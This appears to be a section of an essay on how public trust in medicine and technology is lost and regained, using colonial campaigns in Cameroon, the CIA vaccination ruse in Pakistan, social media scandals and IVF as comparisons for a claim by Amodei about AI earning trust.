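The best evidence comes from the old border between French and British Cameroon. Britain and France divided the territory after the First World War, and the British ran no such campaigns on their side. In 1961 the southern part of British Cameroon voted to join newly independent Cameroon, so people on both sides of that part of the old border now live under the same national government. Within 50 kilometres of the border, places with soil suited to cassava have fewer vaccinations and more refusals on the French side, but not on the British side. If cassava farming itself put people off medicine, the same pattern should appear on both sides.

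People might also refuse a finger prick because they fear an HIV result, but those in heavily visited areas refused the anaemia test more often too. They were also less likely to go to clinics, although clinics were just as close and treatment was no harder to get. They trusted their neighbours, the police and the courts as much as anyone else did. The campaigns seem to have damaged trust only in medicine, unlike the suspicion of every institution at once that Amodei describes.

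### The CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan

In March 2011 Shakil Afridi, a Pakistani doctor working for the CIA, began vaccinating children in Abbottabad against hepatitis B. The CIA wanted DNA from children in a compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. The low-ranking health workers Afridi hired didn't know this. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian exposed the ruse on 11 July. The Pakistani Taliban had been claiming for years that vaccines were a Western plot to sterilise Muslims, and they could now cite a real vaccination campaign that the CIA had used for spying.

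Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022) measured the damage by comparing children born before and after the news in districts where Islamist parties had won larger or smaller shares of the 2008 vote. The researchers expected the propaganda to reach and persuade more parents where those parties were strong. To avoid relying on parents' memories, they counted a vaccination only if the interviewer had seen it on the child's card.

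Vaccination rates fell by between 23 and 39 percent in the districts with the most support for Islamist parties, relative to those with the least. Rates in the two groups had shown no sign of diverging before the ruse became known. Girls' rates fell further than boys', which fits the rumour about sterilisation. Polio cases also rose more in the Islamist districts, though the figures cover only four separate years.

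Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found no change in the number or size of vaccination drives in official records, which suggests that health workers had not stopped visiting hostile districts. Parents in these districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a trained doctor. The effect was concentrated where many people ignored or distrusted the mainstream media. Those media had covered the ruse widely, so the Taliban's campaign probably mattered more than news of the ruse itself. The study compares districts with one another, so it can't measure how far vaccination fell across Pakistan as a whole.

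As far as anyone knows, the vaccine was genuine and safe. Parents had new reason to question the motives of the people offering it, but not to doubt that it worked.

### The impressionable years

All three cases involve an abuse by particular people. Epidemics can also leave distrust behind, even when nobody did anything wrong to start them. The economists Cevat Giray Aksoy, Barry Eichengreen and Orkun Saka looked for this effect using the *impressionable-years hypothesis*, which holds that people form lasting political and social attitudes between about 18 and 25 and change them much less afterwards. If it is true, an epidemic can have a lasting effect on the trust of people who were that age when it struck.

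The psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin tested the hypothesis in 1989 with American surveys that interviewed the same people several times. Attitudes shifted most among the youngest adults and were much more stable from the late twenties onward.

Aksoy, Eichengreen and Saka combined records of epidemics since 1970 with Gallup interviews from about 140 countries. For each person, they calculated the share of the country's population affected by epidemics when that person was 18 to 25. They then compared people of different ages in the same country and survey year, adjusting for the usual differences between age groups. The most heavily exposed people were roughly 5 to 7 percentage points less likely than those with no exposure to have confidence in their national government, believe elections were honest, or approve of their leader. Most people's exposure was far below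 the maximum, so the typical effect is much smaller.

Trust fell mostly among people who had lived through an epidemic under a weak government, and it fell further in democracies, perhaps because voters there expect more. This suggests that people were judging how the authorities coped. But a government that fails to control cholera probably fails at other things in the same years, and people who were young adults then may remember those failures too.

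In a second study, published in 2021, the three economists used a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries to examine attitudes to science. People exposed to an epidemic at the same ages trusted scientists less and were less convinced that scientists' work benefits the public, though they thought no worse of science as an activity. The effect was concentrated among those with little science education. Exposed people were also less likely to have had their children vaccinated. Many of them must have benefited from that work, since scientists usually help to end epidemics. Today's young adults lived through Covid at or near these ages and are now forming their views of AI.

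### How distrust outlives the people who were wronged

Most of the Central Africans who refused a blood test in the 2000s were too young to have met a colonial medical team, so the distrust must have been passed on to them, most likely by their families. Lowes and Montero used the 2004 survey of Cameroon, which recorded ethnicity, to separate the effect of how often the teams had visited a person's own ethnic group from the effect of how often they had visited the groups that person now lived among. Visits to a person's own group had an effect one and a half to three times as large, as one would expect if parents teach their children to be wary. However, the data include only 25 ethnic groups, and the difference between the two effects could be chance.

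Communities also pass down memories of medical abuse. The Eton people of central Cameroon have a song about the French sleeping sickness injections, in which policemen hit anyone who drags their feet. Anthropologists found that a 1990 tetanus vaccination campaign in Cameroon revived memories of the French one, and people resisted the new campaign.

Distrust can also survive without any memory of its cause. A man who stopped seeing doctors in 1972 may have raised sons who never got into the habit and couldn't say why. Stories about the past also change how people interpret their own experiences. Someone who grew up hearing that doctors experiment on people like him will read more into a brusque consultation than someone who didn't. Prior attitudes similarly shaped how people interpreted news about nuclear power in Eiser and White's experiments.

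### Past abuse or present treatment

Many researchers think Tuskegee gets too much of the blame for Black Americans' mistrust of medicine. Black Americans trust doctors less than white Americans do on average, but a 2005 telephone survey in Baltimore found that Black and white residents had similar knowledge of the syphilis study, and that knowing about it did not predict mistrust of medical care. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, describes a larger survey that tested the common assumption that Tuskegee keeps Black people out of medical research. Black respondents were 1.8 times as likely as white ones to score high on a scale of fear about being used as a guinea pig, yet they were just as willing to take part. A review of 20 studies that recorded who agreed to join likewise found only very small differences by race.

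Current treatment may explain the gap if knowledge of the past doesn't. In a 2016 study, about half of the white American medical students and trainee doctors surveyed endorsed at least one false belief about biological differences between races, such as Black people having thicker skin. Those who did made less accurate recommendations for treating a Black patient's pain. Patients who get worse care have a reason to distrust doctors, whatever happened in the past. The objection matters in practice because a hospital that blames its patients' distrust on past abuses has an excuse not to examine the care it gives now.

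It doesn't refute Alsan and Wanamaker, though, because they studied the years just after the news broke, while these surveys asked people what they knew and felt decades later. The two causes may also reinforce each other. *They don't care to study it*, a study of Black and white patients with a blood cancer, attributes Black Americans' reduced contact with health care to both historical and contemporary research abuses. The objection is weaker in Cameroon, where people in heavily visited areas had no more trouble getting treatment than anyone else.

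### Whether later good conduct helped

None of these studies followed a wronged community for decades to see whether better treatment won back its trust, but some offer clues. In Pakistan, the effect weakened for children born after mid-2012. Around that time, vaccinators began carrying religious rulings in favour of the same vaccines and recruited local clerics to vouch for them. The timing is consistent with these endorsements helping, but there was no comparison group, and the shock may also have been fading.

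After Tuskegee, a 1974 law led to ethics review of research on people in the United States, and President Clinton apologised in 1997. In the survey that Claudio describes, Black respondents were two to three times as likely as white ones to say they would join a study despite having heard of Tuskegee or the apology. The researchers suspected that the news had shocked white people more because they had expected better. These answers give little reason to think the apology restored trust.

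More effective medicine did not close the gap in Central Africa. Surveys still found it after safe vaccines had been available there for decades, although they covered too few years to show whether it was narrowing. Lowes and Montero also looked at 215 World Bank projects. In areas with average exposure to the campaigns, health projects scored about one grade lower on the Bank's six-grade scale than they would have without the campaigns, while other projects did no worse. Distrust had kept people away from care that might have changed their minds. Amodei's remedy has the same weakness, because a cure for cancer can win over only patients who agree to take it or who hear about it from someone they believe.

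The most encouraging result comes from Oakland, California, where Alsan and two colleagues randomly assigned Black men to a Black or a non-Black male doctor. Before meeting the doctor, the two groups chose about the same number of preventive services, such as flu jabs and blood tests. After talking to him, the men with a Black doctor were much more likely to accept each service, especially those that involved a needle. The researchers estimated that more Black doctors could cut the gap between Black and white men's deaths from heart disease and strokes by 19 percent. The experiment covered only one visit, so it's unclear whether the men trusted the next doctor they saw.

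## Social media platforms

Social media companies gave people a free benefit they could notice. Someone who finds an old schoolfriend on Facebook knows that Facebook made it possible, whereas a parent cannot see the measles that a vaccine prevented. Americans who use Facebook now value it at about $100 a month on average. Even so, their opinion of the technology industry has fallen for a decade, while the number of people using social media has kept growing.

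### From optimism to suspicion

In the early 2010s, many commentators credited Facebook and Twitter with helping protesters bring down the governments of Tunisia and Egypt. Time magazine had just made Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, its Person of the Year. US opinion was still very favourable in 2015, then quickly became less so. The table's 2015 and 2019 figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact* and from *Techlash?* by Gallup and the Knight Foundation. The last row comes from Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*.

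| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Technology companies have a positive effect on the country | 71% (2015) | 50% (2019) |
| Gallup | Positive view of the internet industry | 60% (2015) | 43% (2019) |
| Gallup | A great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies | 32% (2020) | 20% (June 2026) |

All three questions cover the whole industry, so some of the fall may be due to Amazon or Google. But most news about social media after 2015 was bad. Russian agents posed as Americans on Facebook during the 2016 election, and made-up news stories spread widely. Positive views fell by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, which is unusual in American polling and suggests that party loyalty was not the main cause.

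Gallup and the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, surveyed 1,628 adults in December 2019, and 77 percent said the big internet companies had too much power. Eighty-four percent had little or no trust in social media companies to decide what people may post. Of those who said the companies were too powerful, 88 percent cited possible misuse of customers' data as a reason, and 30 percent said the companies stifled innovation. These people seem to have doubted the companies' motives much more than their competence.

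### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, paid around 300,000 people to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about their users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never heard of the quiz. He passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

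Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data without anyone hacking Facebook. Kozlowska (2018) points out in *Facebook and Data Privacy in the Age of Cambridge Analytica* that this was not exactly a data breach, but that most of the users had not knowingly agreed to it either. In December 2015 Facebook learned what had happened and told the consultancy to delete the data, but it did not tell the users, who found out in March 2018 when a former employee of the consultancy spoke to The Observer and The New York Times. Facebook's leaders then said nothing in public for five days, and Zuckerberg apologised in newspaper advertisements for "a breach of trust", PYMNTS reported.

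The data probably did not change many votes. Britain's data regulator later found that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used standard commercial methods. The case against Facebook was that it had given away people's information without their knowledge and then kept quiet for more than two years. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information, and Facebook had promised to stop. In 2019 the FTC fined it $5 billion for breaking that promise.

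### The 2021 documents

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to The Wall Street Journal and American regulators. The company's researchers had found that about a third of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram, which Facebook owns, made them feel worse. Other documents described a programme that exempted millions of celebrities and politicians from some of the platform's rules, although the company had publicly said it treated everyone alike. Staff had also warned that a 2018 change to how the platform ranked posts was rewarding angry ones.

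Facebook, which renamed itself Meta a few weeks later, replied that the newspaper had picked out the worst results. It said that on eleven other problems, such as loneliness, more of the girls who were struggling had found Instagram helpful than harmful. This is a reasonable point about the research, which relied on girls' own reports and could not show cause. But it doesn't answer the complaint that Facebook kept the results to itself while assuring parents and politicians that its products were safe. The documents gave readers better grounds for distrust than before because they showed what the company knew.

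### Two polls on the same scandal

Estimates of how much trust Facebook lost over the Cambridge Analytica scandal range from none to 52 percentage points. The Ponemon Institute, which studies data protection, had asked Americans since 2011 whether they agreed that Facebook was committed to protecting the privacy of their personal information. *Survey finds public trust in Facebook plummeted after Cambridge Analytical scandal* (Lee, 2018) reports that 67 percent agreed in 2011, 79 percent in 2017 and 27 percent after the scandal. The market research firm Mintel asked Americans whether they trusted well-known companies to keep their personal data secure, and 47 percent did both in February 2018, a month before the news broke, and in May.

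Both results can be right because Ponemon asked about Facebook by name, while Mintel asked about well-known companies in general. A person could stop trusting Facebook and still trust her bank. A third poll, taken that March by Reuters and Ipsos, supports this explanation. PRNEWS's *Just 41% of Americans Trust Facebook to Obey Laws* reports that only 41 percent of Americans trusted Facebook to obey privacy laws, while more than 60 percent trusted Amazon.

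Mintel also asked about security, which most people would take to mean keeping out thieves, and that is largely a matter of competence. Ponemon asked about motives, specifically whether Facebook was committed to privacy. The Cambridge Analytica scandal suggested that Facebook did not much care who had the data, but not that its security was weak.

The direction of Ponemon's result is believable, but its size is less so. Gallup found a much smaller change: the share of Facebook users who were very concerned about invasion of their privacy rose from 30 percent in 2011 to 43 percent in April 2018. Ponemon surveyed people at the height of the news coverage, and many probably wanted to express their anger. According to Fox News, the institute's chairman, Larry Ponemon, told the Financial Times that people had put Facebook on a "high pedestal".

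Users had trusted Facebook for poor reasons. Their trust in its commitment to privacy rose by 12 points between 2011 and 2017, after the FTC had accused the company of deceiving them and while it was hiding what Kogan had done. O'Neill worries about people trusting institutions that do not deserve it, as they did here. When trust fell in 2018, users' opinion of the company became more accurate.

Zuckerberg's apologies had almost no effect on trust in Facebook. After he testified to Congress in April 2018, the share of people who believed the company was committed to privacy went from 27 to 28 percent. The share who thought the government should regulate platforms to protect privacy had risen from 40 to 54 percent since the year before.

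### What people would accept to leave

Economists can estimate what a free product is worth to people by offering them money to give it up. Each participant names the smallest sum for which they would close their account for a month, and the researchers then draw a price at random. If the price is at least as high as that sum, the participant receives the price and has to close the account. Otherwise they keep the account and get no money. Participants do best to answer honestly, because asking for too much may lose them a payment they would have liked, and asking for too little may mean leaving for less than the account is worth to them.

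*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) applied this method and a similar one to 19,923 American users of four platforms. On average, people wanted $101 to give up Facebook for a month, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. The researchers estimated that each platform is worth between $53 billion and $215 billion a year to its American users. Only one in a hundred participants in the later round could receive a real offer, which may have made some of them careless, but smaller experiments with more money at stake have also produced large sums. By the usual standards of economics, these platforms already deliver a very large benefit to their users.

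It is harder to show that the platforms make people happier. For the largest experiment on the question, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They paid a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one. Before and after, all participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

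In one experiment, six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041, which could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. A typical psychological treatment improves such measures by 0.27 standard deviations. People spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other phone apps, so the experiment mainly compared the two platforms with other screen use.

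The study has weaknesses that probably bias its results in opposite directions. It included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, who may value the platforms least and so gain most from a break. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, though the academics had the final say over the analysis. Participants also left individually, while their friends stayed. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) illustrates this problem with an imaginary woman called Alice. If Alice's friends hardly meet in person any more because they are all online, she will be lonely whether or not she has an account, so an experiment that closes only her account cannot detect the harm.

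### A product that many users wish did not exist

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under different conditions. In one, the student would leave alone. In another, the researchers would also ask the other participants at the same university to leave. Finally, they asked what the student would pay, or would need to be paid, for all the participants at the university to leave together.

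| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted to leave if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone, themselves included, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

The TikTok figures imply that the average student keeps using the app even though they would be better off if nobody on campus had it. They would pay $24 for a campus without TikTok, so using it along with everyone else leaves them $24 worse off than if nobody had it. They would need to be paid $55 to quit alone, so being the only one without it would leave them $79 worse off than if nobody had it. Bursztyn and his colleagues call this a *product market trap*. It also gives companies an incentive to win users by making life worse for people who stay away,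 for example by hiding comments from anyone without an account.

In February 2026 Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. If people were not having a good experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" Bursztyn and his colleagues had already asked students why they kept using a platform they wished would disappear. Fear of missing out was the main reason given by 76 percent of these Instagram users and 40 percent of these TikTok users.

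The share of users who feel trapped depends on the measure. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, but 33 percent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the shares were 46 and 57 percent. Some of the difference may arise because the payment measure covered a month without the app on one campus, rather than a world without it, and most TikTok videos come from strangers. The results are better evidence that the students disliked social media in general than of any exact percentage. Only 5 percent wanted a world without Maps, an ordinary app included for comparison.

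American students are not typical users, and older adults may feel much less pressure to join in. The average Instagram user would pay only $6 for the joint exit. Some of the researchers also have an interest in the result, because they founded a company that helps groups of people take breaks from social media together. Until someone runs the experiment on a cross-section of adults, Aral's estimates remain the better guide to what most users think they gain.

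### How use lasts without trust

People can go on using a platform for years after they stop trusting the company. In January 2019, ten months after the Cambridge Analytica story, Consumer Reports found that only about one in ten Facebook account holders had stopped using Facebook because of that scandal or a later one. More than seven in ten said they had changed their behaviour online. One woman near Milwaukee said of her account, "I always threaten that I'm going to delete it," but she kept it because it was the easiest way to see what her relatives were doing.

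Her reason is a *network effect*, which means that a product becomes more useful as more people use it. A user who leaves Facebook loses her contacts as well as the app, and a rival with better privacy is of little use to her until her relatives join it. Aral and his colleagues estimate that personal connections account for between 8 and 24 percent of a platform's value, with the highest share on Facebook. Students in Bursztyn's study valued Instagram about a fifth less, and TikTok nearly a third less, when others at their university might leave. Most of the value therefore comes from entertainment, news and strangers' posts, which a user also loses by leaving.

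Resignation also keeps people on the platforms. In 2015 Joseph Turow, who studies marketing and privacy at the University of Pennsylvania, and two colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Americans. They found that 58 percent wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but accepted that they had little. They concluded that many people had given up on controlling their data and had not agreed to the fair exchange of data for convenience that companies often describe.

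So the number of users a company has is weak evidence that they trust it. It is not even good evidence of acceptance, since many of Bursztyn's students used products that they would have paid to remove. Social media is therefore a difficult case for Amodei. The companies delivered something that people valued, used every day and could see for themselves, and trust fell anyway, apparently because of how the companies behaved. Amodei could fairly reply that a photo-sharing app matters much less than a cure for cancer, and that nobody owes a company gratitude for entertainment. But then the size of the benefit would have to overcome suspicions about motives that a decade of useful products did not.

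### Juries and age limits

In 2026 American courts began to hold the companies responsible for harm to children. On 24 March a New Mexico jury found against Meta. The state had built its case with undercover investigators, who argued that Meta's platforms had become hunting grounds for child predators (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a young woman who said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the Los Angeles trial as a test case for about 2,000 others.

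American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The woman's lawyers avoided this protection by challenging the products' design instead of their content, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* explains. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, and Meta appealed in July. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal ended a federal trial before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with a teenager in October, partway through another trial.

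The companies argued in Los Angeles that no scientific proof exists that social media causes mental illness. The tiny average effects that Allcott and his colleagues found don't settle the question, because an average can hide serious harm to a few people. All the participants were adults, so the experiment also can't show what happens to children. The Instagram effect came mostly from women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it is suggestive at best.

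Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep all children under 16 from having accounts, or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. By mid-January, the government said that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Denmark's government had already agreed on a minimum age of 15, France's National Assembly voted for the same limit in January 2026, and Malaysia announced a minimum age of 16. In the United States, nine states had passed laws regulating minors' use of social media by late 2025, according to Bursztyn and his colleagues, though some only require a parent's permission.

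The trap is a reason for such laws that doesn't depend on proving addiction. If one parent bans Instagram, their child is left out while friends keep using it, but a national age limit takes the friends off too. The limit works only if most children obey it. If half the class lies about its age, the children who follow the rule are still left out.

There is no sign so far that any of this has raised trust in the companies. Gallup interviewed Americans from 1 to 15 June 2026, after the March verdicts and before the $17 billion settlement. Confidence in large technology companies was at its lowest since Gallup first asked in 2020, and the share of Americans with very little or none had risen from 32 to 41 percent in a year. No other institution on Gallup's list had such a surge, so a general loss of confidence in American institutions can't explain it. The verdicts may have contributed, but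 Gallup asked about the whole industry, and unease about AI may account for some of the rise. If the settlement makes Instagram safer, any gain in trust would come later, and Gallup's question is too broad to measure it.

### Younger and older users

Older Americans generally have a lower opinion of internet companies than younger Americans do. In the 2019 survey by Gallup and the Knight Foundation, 56 percent of people aged 55 and over said the companies create more problems than they solve, compared with 37 percent of those under 35. Older people were also more uncomfortable about companies using their personal data and more worried about hate speech.

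Consumer Reports found the opposite pattern earlier that year when it asked only about Facebook. Half of Millennials, then roughly in their twenties and thirties, said Facebook fosters division, against 38 percent of Baby Boomers. Most Boomers said it fosters free speech. Young people may have liked the internet as a whole but thought poorly of Facebook, the platform their parents used. They also had alternatives. Mintel found that many of them used several social media sites a day, while older adults were more likely to rely on Facebook alone.

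The students in Bursztyn's experiment belong to the next generation, who have had social media since childhood, and more than half of them would have preferred a world without Instagram. Bursztyn and his colleagues also cite a 2024 survey in which nearly half of young adults wished that several popular platforms had never been invented. If people only needed time to get used to the platforms, this generation might have been fond of them, but it is not. Their dislike could still be an age effect, because the fear of missing out is probably strongest at 19 and may fade once they have jobs and children. Each survey questioned people only once, so it will take another decade of polling to learn whether the dislike fades with age.

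## In vitro fertilisation, a feared technology that won acceptance

The other four technologies in this comparison all met with lasting distrust, so they can show why that happens but not how often. IVF won people over, and about nine in ten Americans now have no moral objection to it. A single success cannot show how often feared technologies win acceptance either, but it can show what was different when the benefits did persuade people.

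Choosing only successes is just as misleading as choosing only failures. In Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, the science writer Ronald Bailey describes how the public came to welcome contraception, artificial insemination and IVF, and he predicts the same for genetically enhanced children. GM medicines would fit his list, but GM food would not, because most Europeans still don't want it after thirty years.

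### Opinion before and after Louise Brown

Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born on 25 July 1978 in Oldham, England. The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe had fertilised her mother's egg in a laboratory dish and placed the embryo in her mother's womb. According to Bailey, a majority of Americans polled by Harris in 1969 said that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will".

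Gallup began interviewing Americans ten days after the birth, and 93 percent had already heard of it. Interviewers described the procedure and said that some people thought it unnatural, while others welcomed it because it let a married couple have a child. Sixty percent were in favour and 27 percent were opposed. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a volume of evidence for the US health department, includes this poll and a Harris survey of 1,501 women from the same week, in which 52 percent approved, 24 percent disapproved and 24 percent were unsure. Kiefer points out in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that approving of a procedure is easier than having it, but 53 percent told Gallup they would try IVF if they could not otherwise have a child.

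The birth may not explain all of the change since 1969. The two questions differed, and in the years between them the contraceptive pill spread and the Supreme Court legalised abortion, so attitudes may have softened before Louise Brown was born. Some writers also doubt that the public was ever as frightened as the headlines suggested. An article in The Conversation argues that press alarm and anti-abortion groups gave a false picture of public opinion in 1978. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against human genetic engineering, recalls joy and wonder at the birth, and complains that people are rewriting the history in response to public opposition to cloning and "designer babies". Both Bailey and the Center have a stake in present-day debates.

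Most Americans approved of IVF when only one baby had been born through it. They were responding to proof that it could work, years before anyone could measure how much good it did.

Later polls show much wider support. The recent figures in the table come from Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* and the Pew Research Center report *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026).

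| Poll | Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 1978 | Favour or oppose IVF | 60% | 27% |
| Harris, August 1978 (women only) | Approve or disapprove of IVF | 52% | 24% |
| Gallup, May 2024 | IVF is morally acceptable or wrong | 82% | 10% |
| Evans and Corichi, May 2025 | IVF is acceptable or not a moral issue, or is wrong | 89% | 9% |
| Harris, August 1978 (women only) | Doctors should be allowed to discard spare embryos | 45% | 40% |
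| Gallup, May 2024 | Destroying frozen embryos is moral | 49% | 43% |

The first four rows report answers to different questions, and a person can oppose a procedure as unsafe without thinking it immoral. Australia has a better series, because a polling firm there asked the same question 14 times between 1981 and 2001. Approval of IVF for married couples was 77 percent in the first poll. It fell 8 points within a year, perhaps because of publicity about discarded embryos, but had reached 86 percent by 2001.

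In 1978, 21 percent of Americans under 30 opposed IVF. In 2025, when those people were about 65 to 76 years old, Pew found that only 7 percent of Americans over 65 called it morally wrong. The questions differed, but many of those people had probably changed their minds, so acceptance did not grow only because older people died. Today's under-30s have never known a world without IVF, but 14 percent of them call it wrong. They are also more likely than older Americans to object to contraception, so this may have little to do with IVF itself.

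### The objections, and which of them faded

Many scientists thought IVF would not work. The obituary *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)* describes a Cambridge professor who looked at Edwards's photographs of human embryos in 1974 and insisted they were "all dead". Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work in 1971, partly because its advisers wanted more research on monkeys first and partly because they considered overpopulation more pressing than infertility. Scientists and doctors remained hostile for 10 to 15 years, according to *Robert Edwards*, a history of his research.

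LeRoy Walters, who surveyed ethicists' writings on IVF for the Ethics Advisory Board, ranked twelve issues by how often they came up. Risk to the future child came first, the moral status of the embryo second, and the unnaturalness of the method only ninth. By contrast, of the women who told Harris they disapproved of IVF, 47 percent called it unnatural and 30 percent gave moral or religious reasons.

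The theologian Paul Ramsey argued that IVF was an unethical experiment, because nobody can consent to a risk on behalf of a child who does not exist yet. Much of the public also worried about safety, and 63 percent of the women in the Harris survey wanted doctors to hold IVF back until they knew more about birth defects. This objection faded as healthy children were born, now more than ten million of them. The risks were far smaller than many people had feared, although later studies found somewhat more birth defects and many more premature births. This was partly because doctors often transferred several embryos at once and partly because of the parents' infertility itself.

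Churches objected to IVF on principle, so the birth of healthy babies did not resolve their objections. A spokesman for the American Catholic bishops said in 1978 that the ability to alter procreation did not give science the right to do so, and the Catholic Church still teaches that IVF is wrong. But most American Catholics have not shared that view. In 1978, 56 percent of them favoured the procedure, and in 2025 only 15 percent called it morally wrong.

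Critics also warned about where IVF would lead. The sociologist Bernard Barber, who supported the research, listed their fears for the Ethics Advisory Board, including surrogate mothers for hire, commercial egg banks and cloned people. The first two now exist. Many people have come to accept surrogacy, though opinion varies by country. In *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026), an Ipsos survey commissioned by the British fertility charity Progress Educational Trust, 64 percent of people in the UK thought surrogacy should be legal, compared with 43 percent in Spain and Italy, where it is not. The critics predicted some of the consequences correctly but were wrong to assume that later generations would object to them as strongly.

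Opinion on discarding embryos is still almost evenly divided, as it was in 1978 (see the last two rows of the table). That year the ethicists André Hellegers and Richard McCormick pointed out that Edwards and Steptoe had lost about 200 transferred embryos before their first success. The birth of a healthy child does not answer the objection of people who think the discarded embryos were also children.

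### Why this benefit persuaded people

Anyone could see the benefit of IVF in a photograph of Louise Brown, without needing a statistical model. Her parents, Lesley and John, had tried for nine years to have a child. IVF also met a need that many people recognised. In the Harris survey, 28 percent of women said they had failed to conceive after a year of trying or that a doctor had told them they would have trouble.

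The Browns chose the treatment, and most of the risk fell on the family that stood to gain. IVF didn't expose neighbours to radiation or put anything in other people's food, and anyone who thought it wicked could refuse it. The Browns' choice could have been better informed, though. Barber had visited Edwards in 1973 and was satisfied with how he obtained consent, but Lesley Brown later recalled assuming that hundreds of babies had already been born this way.

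Approval depended heavily on who would receive the treatment. Eighty-five percent of the women in the Harris survey thought IVF should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, but only 22 percent would have offered it to infertile single women and 11 percent to gay people. Three-quarters wanted doctors to try every other method first.

IVF also differs from the distrusted technologies in that people feared the procedure more than they suspected the people in charge of it. No company had hidden an accident, and no minister had made false assurances about IVF. A successful birth could show that the procedure worked, but it could not have resolved a suspicion that someone was lying. A cancer cure would share most of IVF's advantages, so IVF is the best precedent for Amodei's claim, but the suspicion he describes is about motives.

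### The Warnock inquiry and British licensing

In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into IVF and embryo research. It did so before any disaster, whereas Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, and Britain its food safety regulator, only after one. The inquiry's 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and social workers, and they took evidence from the public. Their 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that stage an embryo develops the first trace of a body axis and can no longer split into twins. Three members dissented because they wanted no embryo research at all.

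The argument continued after the report. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won its first big vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, and failed only because it ran out of time. Supporters of the research spent the next five years making their case, stressing that it could help families avoid inherited diseases. According to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, this had been one of the two main aims in Edwards and Steptoe's rejected grant application. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos screened to avoid such diseases. MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. The prospect of healthy children again helped to persuade people, this time within a formal process where opponents could argue their case and be outvoted.

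The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began work in 1991. It licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research, and keeps a record of every treatment. Most of its members must come from outside medicine and embryo research. In June 2026, Baroness Deech, a former chair, told the House of Lords that the job was to explain the science and its ethical problems "in language that everyone could understand" (Hansard, 2026). She had called the debate to ask whether the law was still adequate.

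### Light regulation in the United States

The Ethics Advisory Board had reached similar conclusions five years before Warnock. In May 1979 it found IVF research ethically acceptable under certain conditions, including a 14-day limit, but the government never acted on its advice and let the board lapse in 1980. Federal rules required the board's approval before any grant for IVF research, so without a board the government could not fund any. Congress later banned federal money for research that destroys embryos.

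American IVF therefore grew up in private clinics. Since 1992 federal law has required them to report their success rates, and other federal rules cover laboratory testing and infection from donors, but no national body licenses the treatment as the HFEA does. Doctors mostly rely on guidelines from their own professional societies. In 2009 a 33-year-old Californian woman gave birth to octuplets after her doctor transferred 12 embryos. British rules would have allowed him to transfer only two. California revoked his licence in 2011.

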